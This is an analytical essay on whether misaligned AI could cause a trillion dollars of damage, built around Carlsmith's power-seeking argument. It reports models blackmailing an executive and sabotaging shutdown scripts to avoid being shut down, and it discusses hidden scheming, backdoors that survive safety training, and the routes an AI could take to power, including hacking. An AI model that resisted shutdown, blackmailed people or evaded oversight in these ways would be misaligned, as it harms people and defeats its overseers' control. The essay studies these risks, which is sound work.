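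Garfinkel also asks how training could accidentally produce a system willing and able to take over the world. Many kinds of behavior lie between that and a helpful personal assistant, including clumsy attempts at manipulation and violence. People would have to keep rewarding worse and worse conduct over a long period for ordinary feedback to lead from one to the other. Carlsmith answers that he worries more about systems that behave well for bad reasons. A system trained to do science might acquire the objective of learning as much as possible, work out that it will learn more if people trust and deploy it, and behave perfectly until they can no longer stop it. Its trainers would then be rewarding the scheming along with the good behavior. He admits that this is "a pretty specific kind of story", and that he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

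Both men see promise in training systems to dislike power-seeking itself, even if their other objectives are imperfect. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly argues that safety depends mostly on motives to reject rogue actions, and much less on whether AI systems want the same long-term outcomes as people. In the formula above, this means raising *I* instead of lowering *A*. However, a system may find a harmful action just outside the prohibition. Carlsmith's example is a system that learns not to murder people and freezes them instead. Developers also can't simply train in an aversion to seeking any power, because we want AI systems to seek some kinds, such as useful information.

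Much of Garfinkel's case bears on premise 3. He gave that premise only 15%, but he still gave the high-impact premise 50%. Anyone judging the high-impact premise has to suppose that his optimism about training was largely mistaken. How strong a motive misaligned systems would still have to seek power on a large scale then depends on why it was mistaken.

Training might fail because its lessons don't carry over to every new situation. Garfinkel describes a system that learns to avoid doors with "EXIT" in green paint and then walks through one with "EXIT" in red. Such failures would probably be scattered and mostly small, and he thinks only an extremely large one would turn a system trained against all coercion into a conqueror. Training might also fail because systems hide their aims, as in Carlsmith's story about the science system. A system that behaves well for months in order to gain power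 later must have a long time horizon and a strong interest in that power. An assessor who thinks hidden aims are the more likely explanation should therefore expect much more ambitious motives than one who expects gaps in what the systems learned.

### Thorstad's objection and the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad divides instrumental convergence into three claims. The weakest is that some things, such as money, would be useful to agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that writers often defend the weakest claim and then rely on a stronger one. Agents have several goals, and the fact that money is useful for one goal doesn't show that an agent will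 sacrifice the others to get it.

The high-impact premise requires a claim stronger than the second but weaker than the third. Thorstad's objection to the step from usefulness to pursuit therefore counts against the premise in full, but his objection to the last step counts against it only in part.

He also asks how misaligned a system would have to be. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. To accept human disempowerment, a system would have to care far too little about preventing it, or care so much about another goal that the goal outweighed it. To accept a trillion dollars of damage, a system would need one of the same two flaws in milder form.

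Thorstad doubts that the known examples of faulty training come close to this. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes are much less likely in a language model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. To illustrate, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused, giving moral reasons.

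This is better evidence of what the model understands than of what would motivate it. Carlsmith had already argued that advanced systems will probably understand what we want, and that the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. A system that understood what we want but didn't care about it could have given the same answer. Still, the test is evidence against the old picture of a machine that follows a badly worded command literally, and Thorstad is right that many arguments for extreme misalignment depend on that picture.

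Some researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, because most later theorems build on it. They model an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and chooses the policy with the highest total reward over time, giving later rewards less weight. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of states, and the agent can reach each set only through its own action. Suppose also that, after relabeling states, the first set offers every option the second does, and perhaps more. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal.

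In a small example, an agent can shut itself down, enter a left-hand room with one place to stay, or enter a right-hand room with two. It is very patient, so only the reward in its final location matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final locations. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of them, on the left-hand room in 6 and on the right-hand room in 12, so the agent avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24. With 999 places to stay and one shutdown state, it would avoid shutdown in 999 of every 1,000 cases.

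The mathematics is sound, but it gives the probability that a real system will resist shutdown only if we assume that training assigns rewards more or less at random. Thorstad illustrates the problem with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most ways of rearranging the values favor a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one.

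Garfinkel makes almost the same point with a toy car that can either leave its engine off or turn it on and choose a speed. Adding thousands of finer speed settings makes the number of possible trips with the engine on enormous, but it doesn't make it harder to teach the car to leave its engine off.

Thorstad calls his second objection the Dreamland Problem. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the theorem's method of counting, most ways of shuffling the rewards now favor going to Dreamland. If that result is a good guide to behavior, designers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep in one state and in another, then counting states was also a poor guide to whether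 agents would avoid shutdown.

The theorem is even less informative about scale. It ranks a larger set of options above a smaller one, but does not measure the harm an agent would do to get the larger set. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that they give little argument for this. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people could also reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

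These theorems should therefore carry very little weight in an assessment of the high-impact premise. Carlsmith's informal argument doesn't need them, because it concerns a system that already has a problematic objective and doesn't depend on counting possible objectives. Thorstad claims only that the leading defenses fail to establish large-scale power-seeking. Someone who agrees with him has less reason to be confident that it will happen, but still needs a separate argument to be confident that it won't.

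### Experiments on motives

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested 16 language models from several developers as agents inside invented companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

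The researchers had made blackmail unusually tempting by leaving the models few other ways to avoid replacement and placing the compromising information close to the threat. They knew of no such behavior in real use. The models may also have recognized the setup as a test, though it isn't obvious which way this would bias the result. In a separate version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that the situation was a test.

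The experiment is better evidence about whether models will refrain from wrongdoing than about how much power they would seek. Many models were willing to do something plainly wrong when they had a strong enough reason, which counts against the hope that moral understanding alone will restrain them. But little power was at stake. The models were trying to stay in operation and keep doing their assigned work, and none had an opportunity to seek power on the scale described in the high-impact premise.

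Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, investigated shutdown more directly in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). It gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

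Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers clarified that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some other models still interfered with shutdown in its own tests, even when explicitly told not to.

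If Rajamanoharan and Nanda are right about o3, it was only trying to finish its work and had no independent wish to survive. That fits Carlsmith's prediction in one respect, since staying on was useful for the task and the model recognized this. It also suggests a modest motive, because such a system has no reason to resist shutdown once it has solved the last problem. How much power it would seek in other settings might depend mainly on how large a task people gave it and how clearly they told it when to stop.

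## Capability: could they cause a trillion dollars of damage?

A system can have strong reasons to seek power and still be too weak to do much harm. Premise 1 may not rule this out, even though it is about systems with advanced capability, because Carlsmith defined advanced capability by what brings power "in today's world", and he was writing in April 2021. The damage has to happen in the world where the systems operate, possibly decades later.

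### Advanced by the standards of 2021

Carlsmith expects that later world to be much better at detecting and containing misbehaving AI, partly because the defenders will have advanced AI too. A system that could break into computers better than anyone alive in 2021 might be only mediocre at it in 2045, if every bank has by then checked its software with a better system. He cites the researcher Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". A system has a supercapability if it is extraordinarily good at something, but this gives it a superpower only if others can't match or counter it.

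An AI system that outperforms the best individual humans may not outperform the best organizations. A thief who breaks into a bank's computers has to beat its security staff, the companies that supply its software, the police, and the other banks that trace the money. But an AI system may run as thousands of copies, which could work together. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a "better than human" system can do anything physically possible, but also against confidently ruling out strategies because people haven't thought of them.

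These cautions weigh less against the high-impact premise (premise 4) than against the disempowerment premise (premise 5), because a failed attempt to gain power can be very expensive. Suppose a system tries to take control of a shipping company's computers, and the staff remove it by shutting everything down for three weeks. The system has gained nothing, but the company's three weeks of lost business count toward the damage. Premise 4 requires only that AI systems do enough damage before they lose, while premise 5 requires them to overcome human opposition and keep the power they gain.

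### Routes to power and their limits

Carlsmith lists ways in which a misaligned system might gain power, mainly to show that getting from seeking power to having it is difficult.

Money is the most familiar source of power. An AI system could get it by stealing, investing, selling goods and services, or gaining influence over rich people. How much it could get would depend on its starting position, its abilities and its competition. For example, other AI systems may already have taken the easy profits from trading shares. Earning money honestly does no damage in itself, so theft counts more than trading towards the trillion-dollar damage threshold.

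With more computing power, a system could run more copies of itself, run them faster or train new systems. It might hack, buy, rent or manufacture the computers it needs. But an economy that relies on AI will have many other uses for the same computers, and a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Stealing computing time is quicker, though the owners of expensive machines have good reason to watch for unauthorized use.

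Hacking makes several of the other routes easier, because software increasingly controls money, computers and machinery. Carlsmith's general constraint about defenses applies here, since an attack's success depends on the security in place at the time.

Automated infrastructure includes factories, laboratories, vehicles, electrical grids and weapons. A system can control these much more easily if they don't need human workers, so this route depends on how much of the world people have automated by then. Unlike most of the other limits, this one is likely to weaken with time, so a misaligned system in 2060 may be able to control far more machinery than one in 2030.

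A system could also get people to work for it by paying them, making promises, persuading them or threatening them. How useful this would be depends on how much the economy still relies on people and what machinery the system already controls. But human helpers can change their minds or go to the police.

Social influence includes more than hiring helpers. Carlsmith's examples include manipulating political debate, lobbying against monitoring and weakening the institutions that would respond to an emergency. He names no specific limit on such influence. The harm is hard to measure in dollars, and much of it would be indirect. For example, a system that persuaded a government to relax its inspections might cause no damage that year but a great deal five years later.

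Finally, copies of a system might share information and coordinate much better than human groups do. Carlsmith says this could be a substantial advantage, and he gives no specific limit on it either. He also notes that misaligned systems may have to compete with one another, but the high-impact premise doesn't require them to coordinate.

Almost all of these routes are harder once people notice and try to stop the system. Building factories or developing new technology is difficult to hide, while breaking into computers can be quick and needs no buildings. Hacking is therefore the natural route to assess first, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly than most of the others.

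### What digital disasters cost

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a small Ukrainian software company to businesses around the world. The US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. The attack closed ports and cost the shipping company Maersk $300 million, though the security firm ESET said 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

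Estimates of the total differ by more than a factor of ten. Within weeks, the risk modeling firm Cyence put the economic cost at $850 million (Fortune, 2017). The drug company Merck later put its own damage at about $870 million, and the White House estimated the total at $10 billion.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled computers worldwide, grounding planes and closing businesses for days. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* estimates the direct loss to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, so the global total must have been higher.

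Insurers have also modeled attacks that haven't happened. Shen (2017), in *A Single Extreme Cyberattack Could Cost the U.S. More than Hurricane Katrina*, describes a model by Cyence and the insurance marketplace Lloyd's of London in which the United States could lose as much as $121.4 billion. Lloyd's (2023), working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, later modeled an attack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. It estimated the loss in global output over five years at $2.2 trillion in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the most extreme, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion.

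| Event | Estimated cost | Number needed to reach $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, Cyence's early estimate | $0.85 billion | about 1,180 |
| NotPetya, White House estimate | $10 billion | 100 |
| CrowdStrike outage, large US companies only | $5.4 billion | about 185 |
| Extreme attack on the US, 2017 model | $121.4 billion | about 8 |
| Payments attack, 2023 model, mildest version | $2.2 trillion | less than half of one |
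| Payments attack, 2023 model, weighted average | $3.5 trillion | less than a third of one |

These costs are in the dollars of different years, but adjusting them to 2021 dollars would change little. More importantly, they measure different things. Parametrix counts direct losses to a few hundred companies, while Lloyd's counts lost output across the world economy, including at businesses the attack doesn't hit directly. This difference explains part of the enormous gap between the costs of the real events and the cost of the modeled one.

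The rest of the damage depends on how much of the economy relies on the target and how long the target fails. An outage like CrowdStrike's in 2024 would cost about $1 trillion if it happened every day for six months. Companies could remove CrowdStrike's faulty update as soon as they had instructions, because nothing was working against them. An AI system trying to stay in their computers could make recovery take much longer.

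The Lloyd's scenario is weak evidence about likelihood. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* quotes the research as saying that such attacks "have never been seen". Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% probability within five years but also calls it a one-in-30-year event, which would make the five-year probability about 16%, so the two figures can't both be right. The scenario is more useful for showing that one successful attack on the right target could cause a trillion dollars of damage, even if a long series of ordinary attacks would not.

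An assessor should not assume that a power-seeking system would choose the most expensive attack it could carry out. If the system is seeking money, it needs payments to keep working, so it would have a reason to disrupt them only if the disruption helped it in some other way, for example as a threat or by keeping people too busy to remove it. People might also have to suspend payments themselves to remove the system.

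The damage could also accumulate slowly. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that all malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. Misaligned AI systems that did that much damage every year would take 9 to 18 years to reach $1 trillion, and people would have to fail to stop them throughout that time.

Damage outside computer networks could be even greater. Carlsmith includes biological weapons among the means of destruction that a misaligned system might use or threaten to use. Lloyd's (2024) modeled the economic loss from a future pandemic at $7.3 trillion in the mildest scenario and $41.7 trillion in the most extreme. Even the lower figure is more than seven times the threshold, though the model doesn't estimate whether an AI system could start a pandemic.

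### What current systems can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

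In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable because the existing tasks were too short. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days from 16 hours, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about two and a half years. This extrapolates beyond anything METR has measured.

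These are mostly software tasks, and failing one has no consequences. A 50% success rate may be good enough for an assistant whose user can ask it to try again, but it is much less useful to a system that has to stay hidden, because one conspicuous failure could get it shut down. Longer horizons are evidence that systems can carry out more complicated plans, but they don't measure how those plans would fare against opposition.

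The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to answering this question by testing models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI built it because real attacks require long sequences of actions, which tests of single skills don't measure. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models began with access to them. AISI notes that the ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts.

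In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's own system for rating dangerous capabilities. The designation reflects OpenAI's judgment of the model's capabilities and does not assess its motivations.

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a much harder range that it had spent five months building. The range represents the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2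 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The models had only an objective and no hints about how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this on its earlier ranges. In OpenAI's favor, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that this behavior supports a Critical rating for both models.

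Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, attempts on ten thousand similar networks would cost less than $2 million, so the cost of computing would not be much of an obstacle to large-scale attacks. Defenders could pay the same $168 to look for weaknesses in their own networks first.

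Zero Energy still lacked the most important defenses. It had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and one of the network's security features was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organizations use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the Centre also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

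The models had another advantage because a configuration error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. As Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, breaking into a network is different from starting inside it. This difference matters a great deal for judging what criminals could do with such a model, but less for the high-impact premise. A misaligned agent would often start inside with valid credentials, because companies usually give the AI agents they deploy access to internal systems so that the agents can do their jobs.

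The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since more computing time or better supporting software might improve it. The result is also a floor for the high-impact premise, because the best systems deployed before 2070 will presumably be better than the best models of 2026.

None of these tests involves running factories, organizing human helpers, or holding on to stolen money or computers for months while people search for the thief. They do give good reason to think that weak digital defenses won't stop an APS system. We are still mostly guessing about whether strong defenses will, because that depends on how quickly defenders improve.

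### Soares's narrow band

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, says he thinks very few systems will be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone. As AI progresses, the most advanced systems would probably pass quickly through this narrow range of capability.

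His reason is that better thinking can suddenly increase what a system can do. A million hours of work on a difficult engineering problem might be useless if done by six-year-olds but useful if done by fourteen-year-olds. If AI improves from one level to the other over a weekend, there is little time for a disaster of intermediate size. He also said that a trillion dollars is no longer a huge amount and that he would make the same argument about ten trillion.

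If Soares is right, trillion-dollar disasters that people survive and correct will be rare. The high-impact premise can still be just as probable as before, because a takeover would also pass the trillion-dollar threshold.

Carlsmith's 2021 credences imply that, out of 100 futures in which the first three premises are true, AI power-seeking does a trillion dollars of damage in 65. It leads to disempowerment in 26 of those 65, and people regain control in the other 39. With a narrower band, it might lead to disempowerment in 60 of the 65, with people regaining control in the other 5. The probability of premise 4 would still be 65%, but the probability of premise 5 would rise from 40% to about 92%. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this point. In reply to Soares, he said he had been thinking of revising premise 5 because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment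 may be more closely linked than he had allowed.

A narrow band can lower the probability of premise 4 only if it is narrow because a trillion dollars of damage requires more capability. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 10, and the most capable misaligned system before 2070 is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. If a trillion dollars of damage requires level 4 and a takeover requires level 8, the probability of premise 4 is 60%. If a takeover requires only level 5, the band is narrower but the probability stays at 60%. If instead the damage requires level 7 and a takeover still requires level 8, the probability falls to 30%. Survivable disasters have a probability of 10% in both of the narrower cases.

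Soares's comparison with children suggests that the band is narrow partly because its lower end is high, since he thinks large amounts of weaker thinking may achieve very little. This hardly affects his own estimate, because he expects AI to pass both ends of the band. It should affect the estimate of someone who agrees that the band is narrow but thinks progress may stall below it.

The Zero Energy results may overstate how sudden the gains were, because a test with a single pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden. One model failed every time, and the next two succeeded in every completed run. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare two of the same models on 226 separate challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That improvement is large, but much smaller than a change from complete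 failure to complete success. Real targets may have pass marks too, since a bank may lose nothing if an attack fails at one necessary step.

### Failures that grow by degrees

Carlsmith finds it plausible that misaligned systems will cause a series of increasingly serious failures, which people manage to contain. Systems might first steal money, then take control of infrastructure or manipulate large numbers of people. In his reply to Soares, he compared AI with aircraft. The first powered planes flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years of improvement. He granted that the difference between one AI model and a much larger successor might be big enough to produce a jump in capability. But he mainly expected people to have years of experience with APS systems, and AI tools to help them.

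The size of the threshold favors this picture. Lloyd's equates its $41.7 trillion pandemic scenario with a 6.4% reduction in global output over five years, which puts total output at about $650 trillion. A trillion dollars is roughly 0.15% of that. It seems that a great many systems could be capable of destroying that much without being able to permanently overcome every government and army. The threshold is fixed in 2021 dollars, so it will become easier to reach as the economy grows.

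Uneven abilities widen the band further. An APS system that was superb at hacking but poor at everything else might do enormous damage to payments and communications. It would still depend on people to generate its electricity and repair its computers, so defeating them would endanger its own operation. A possible answer from Soares is that a system good enough at general reasoning would not stay poor at everything else for long. The strength of this answer depends on whether the systems can improve themselves, which Carlsmith notes may require computing power, data and slow experiments in the physical world.

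Gradual progress makes survivable trillion-dollar disasters more likely than Soares expects, but it also means that disasters costing $1 billion or $50 billion will probably come first, giving defenders time to strengthen the systems that failed. Sudden progress would give them fewer such chances. Gradual progress therefore doesn't make the high-impact premise more likely overall. An assessor who expects it should give more weight to how people would respond to the smaller failures, and less to whether the most capable systems of 2070 could do a trillion dollars of damage against the defenses of 2026.

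## Opportunity: would people deploy such systems and fail to stop them?

A misaligned system capable of a trillion dollars of damage can do it only if someone deploys it with access to things worth taking and people then fail to stop it in time. An assessor should judge deployment and correction separately, because they depend on different people. Managers and officials decide whether to deploy a system, usually when it has tested well and competitors are close behind. Stopping it is up to security staff, other companies, regulators and courts, who can learn from earlier failures. An assessor could therefore expect managers to deploy a dangerous system and still expect others to stop it in time.

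### Why people would use systems they can't fully trust

Most badly behaved systems will stay in the laboratory because nobody wants them. Carlsmith gives the example of house-cleaning robots. If engineers can't stop the robots from killing cats, we should expect few people to buy them, and so few cats to die. Even a reckless company has little use for a system that ignores instructions. The misaligned systems that people deploy will therefore be the ones that do well in tests.

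Good test results are weaker evidence than they look. Developers can't try out every situation a system will meet, especially if the world is changing quickly and the system keeps learning after its release. Testing can also select for systems that behave well only in tests. Carlsmith cites a simple case from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying evolution in simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they copied themselves. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms had no understanding of the test, but they evolved to recognize the test environment and stop copying there. When Ofria made the test harder to recognize, they evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so some of them got through.

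Managers may deploy an unsafe system because they have seen only good results and believe it is safe. They may also deploy it despite having doubts, for profit, prestige, military power or the chance to cure a disease, or because a competitor is about to deploy something similar. Many of these benefits don't depend on the system being safe, since a system that will steal from its owners in six years can earn them a lot of money before then.

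Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company that deploys the system. Suppose a company expects to make $2 billion from a system that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. If the company is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion and deployment looks worthwhile. But the expected loss to society as a whole is $5 billion, which outweighs the gain. Stricter liability wouldn't fix this, because a bankrupt company can't pay the rest of the damages, but a regulator could require insurance or forbid the deployment.

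Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, but he notes that a big enough AI disaster could also hurt the managers and their families, which gives them a better reason for caution than most polluters have. That reason is still weak if each deployment adds only slightly to the total risk. And some people knowingly risk death for power, victory or scientific discovery.

Competition can make developers less cautious. Safety work takes time that could go into making a system more capable, so a company that would have tested for another year may stop early if a rival is catching up. The rival then has a reason to do the same. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first without racing to the bottom on safety, and he suggests that regulation, legal liability and market forces may be the reason. How much competition raises the probability of the high-impact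 premise depends on whether AI developers face similar constraints by the time they can build APS systems.

Carlsmith illustrates the temptation to use misaligned but useful AI systems by imagining a species of chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to be much more intelligent than humans. The scientists keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people, and they would seize power if it got them better food and entertainment. But they can design vaccines and clean energy technology, and they are excellent at business and military strategy. When a new pandemic starts, there is strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Then a politician wants their help to win a senate race, and people who refuse to use the chimpanzees start losing to people who use them. As people use the chimpanzees in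 more ways, some of the chimpanzees get opportunities to seize power.

The scientists in this story know what the chimpanzees are like, so nobody has to be fooled. The story also shows how exposure can grow after the original decision to deploy. Premise 3 already supposes that misaligned systems would receive some input on which they seek power. People decide, one use at a time, how much the systems could take when that happens.

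The analogy isn't evidence about whether AI systems will be both brilliant and indifferent to us, because Carlsmith stipulates that the chimpanzees are. It also leaves out the precautions people could take. For example, people could ask a chimpanzee for a vaccine design and have human scientists check it, which would give the chimpanzee much less influence than letting it control the laboratory.

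In their exchange about the report, Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about how careful people would be. Carlsmith expected long delays between developing a system and using it widely. He doubted that an army would give its first advanced system control of its nuclear weapons, and he pointed to the slow adoption of electricity and self-driving cars. Soares expected developers to feel so cornered that someone would use a system even if it didn't look very safe. Given strong incentives and systems that look attractive, it would be surprising if every organization held back until 2070. Slow adoption is more likely to limit early damage and give people time to respond than to prevent deployment.

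### Fifty deployers

Carlsmith expects the number of organizations able to build APS systems to grow unless people work to prevent it. Suppose that 50 organizations each deploy one, and that each correctly estimates a 2% chance that its own system will fail seriously, independently of the others. The chance of at least one serious failure is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. It would be about 10% with 5 organizations and about 98% with 200.

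The organizations that deploy these systems may be the ones that underestimate the risk. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, if 50 organizations estimate the danger of similar systems, those with the lowest estimates are the most likely to deploy, and some of their estimates will be low by mistake.

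The 64% figure depends on the failures being independent. If all 50 organizations used the same system, and it failed either everywhere or nowhere, the chance of any failure would be only 2%, but all 50 would fail at once. Simultaneous failures matter for the high-impact premise because a single serious failure may cost far less than $1 trillion. The table assumes that each failure costs $50 billion, so 20 failures would reach the threshold. Each organization has the same 2% chance of failure in every row.

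| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| The organizations fail independently. | 64% | practically zero |
| There is a 4% chance of a shared flaw, which gives each organization a 50% chance of failure. Without the flaw, none fail. | 4% | 3.8% |
| Either all 50 fail or none do. | 2% | 2% |

The expected damage is $50 billion in all three rows. Correlation makes it more likely that nothing goes wrong, but if something does go wrong, the total is much more likely to reach a trillion dollars. An assessor who stops at the 64% has estimated the chance of a bad accident, not the probability of the high-impact premise.

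A single failure could also reach the threshold if it spread. If the 50 organizations fail independently and 1 serious failure in 20 grows into a trillion-dollar disaster, each organization has a 0.1% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one does is then about 5%.

In practice, AI developers would share a major source of failure. In a reply to one reviewer, Carlsmith argued that the alignment of different systems depends on whether anyone has worked out how to build aligned APS systems. If nobody has, every APS system that gets built will be misaligned. Under premise 3, the world is at least close to this situation, so an assessor who accepts the premise should expect failures to be more common than 2% per organization and more likely to happen together.

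Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether the safety techniques that protect a single system tend to fail together. If a system has ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing and each enough to keep it safe, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they all fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared. One of these conditions is that developers are unable or unwilling to accept the drawbacks of safety techniques, such as worse performance. Competition could therefore weaken several protections at the same companies at once. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how often techniques fail together, but it gives a reason to distrust a company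 that reaches its 2% by multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards.

The length of time matters too. If the 2% is the chance of failure per year rather than over the whole period, at least one failure within ten years is almost certain. But that assumes nobody changes anything after the earlier failures, and people usually do.

### Early warnings and what people do with them

Correction can be as easy as noticing that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shutting it down, but it is much harder if the system has already copied itself to an unknown number of computers. Optimists expect most misaligned power-seeking to be easy to correct at first, because weak systems are less able to resist and, being worse at predicting when people will catch them, are likely to try too early and fail. Garfinkel argued in 2020 that, if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem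 well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably wouldn't keep building systems that repeatedly fail in the same horrible way.

Carlsmith agrees that such warning shots are likely. Developers may produce them on purpose, by tempting systems to seek power in environments that the developers are confident they can control. He would rather the warnings came early, while the systems are easy to stop and researchers still have time to work on the problem.

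A serious failure could set off what Carlsmith calls corrective feedback loops: the developer recalls the product, other companies change their safety practices, legislators pass new laws, customers become warier, and governments negotiate agreements. After a frightening enough failure, governments might agree on large-scale bans that would have seemed out of the question a year earlier. Each response changes the conditions for the next deployment, so an estimate based on a fixed rate of failure can be much too high.

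The chance of a trillion-dollar failure depends heavily on how many warnings people get first. Suppose that AI failures grow from $1 billion to $10 billion to $100 billion before one reaches $1 trillion, and that after each of the three smaller failures people have a 50% chance of fixing the problem for good. The chance that they miss all three opportunities is only 12.5%. But whatever made people miss one opportunity may also make them miss the next. Suppose instead that the world is equally likely to be competent, with a 90% chance of fixing the problem each time, or incompetent, with a 10% chance. The average chance of a fix after the first failure is still 50%, but the chance of missing all three opportunities rises to about 36%. If people respond badly to the first failure, an assessor should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that people will fix the problem after the next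 one.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why people might miss all their chances. They may notice a problem but fail to solve it, or their repair may change only the behavior they noticed. If developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect, and the training may even show it which lies those are. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that gives some support to this worry. The experimenters started with a model that misbehaved only when its instructions contained a certain trigger, and several standard safety methods together failed to remove the behavior. The experiment shows that such behavior can survive an attempt to remove it, but not that the behavior would arise by accident.

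Warnings may also become rarer even if developers haven't improved the systems' objectives. A more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people will detect, so it makes fewer attempts that fail. People may then conclude that they have solved the problem, or that earlier systems misbehaved only because they weren't intelligent enough. Carlsmith adds that the period of clumsy attempts could be very short, because understanding why power is useful may require much the same abilities as understanding how to avoid getting caught.

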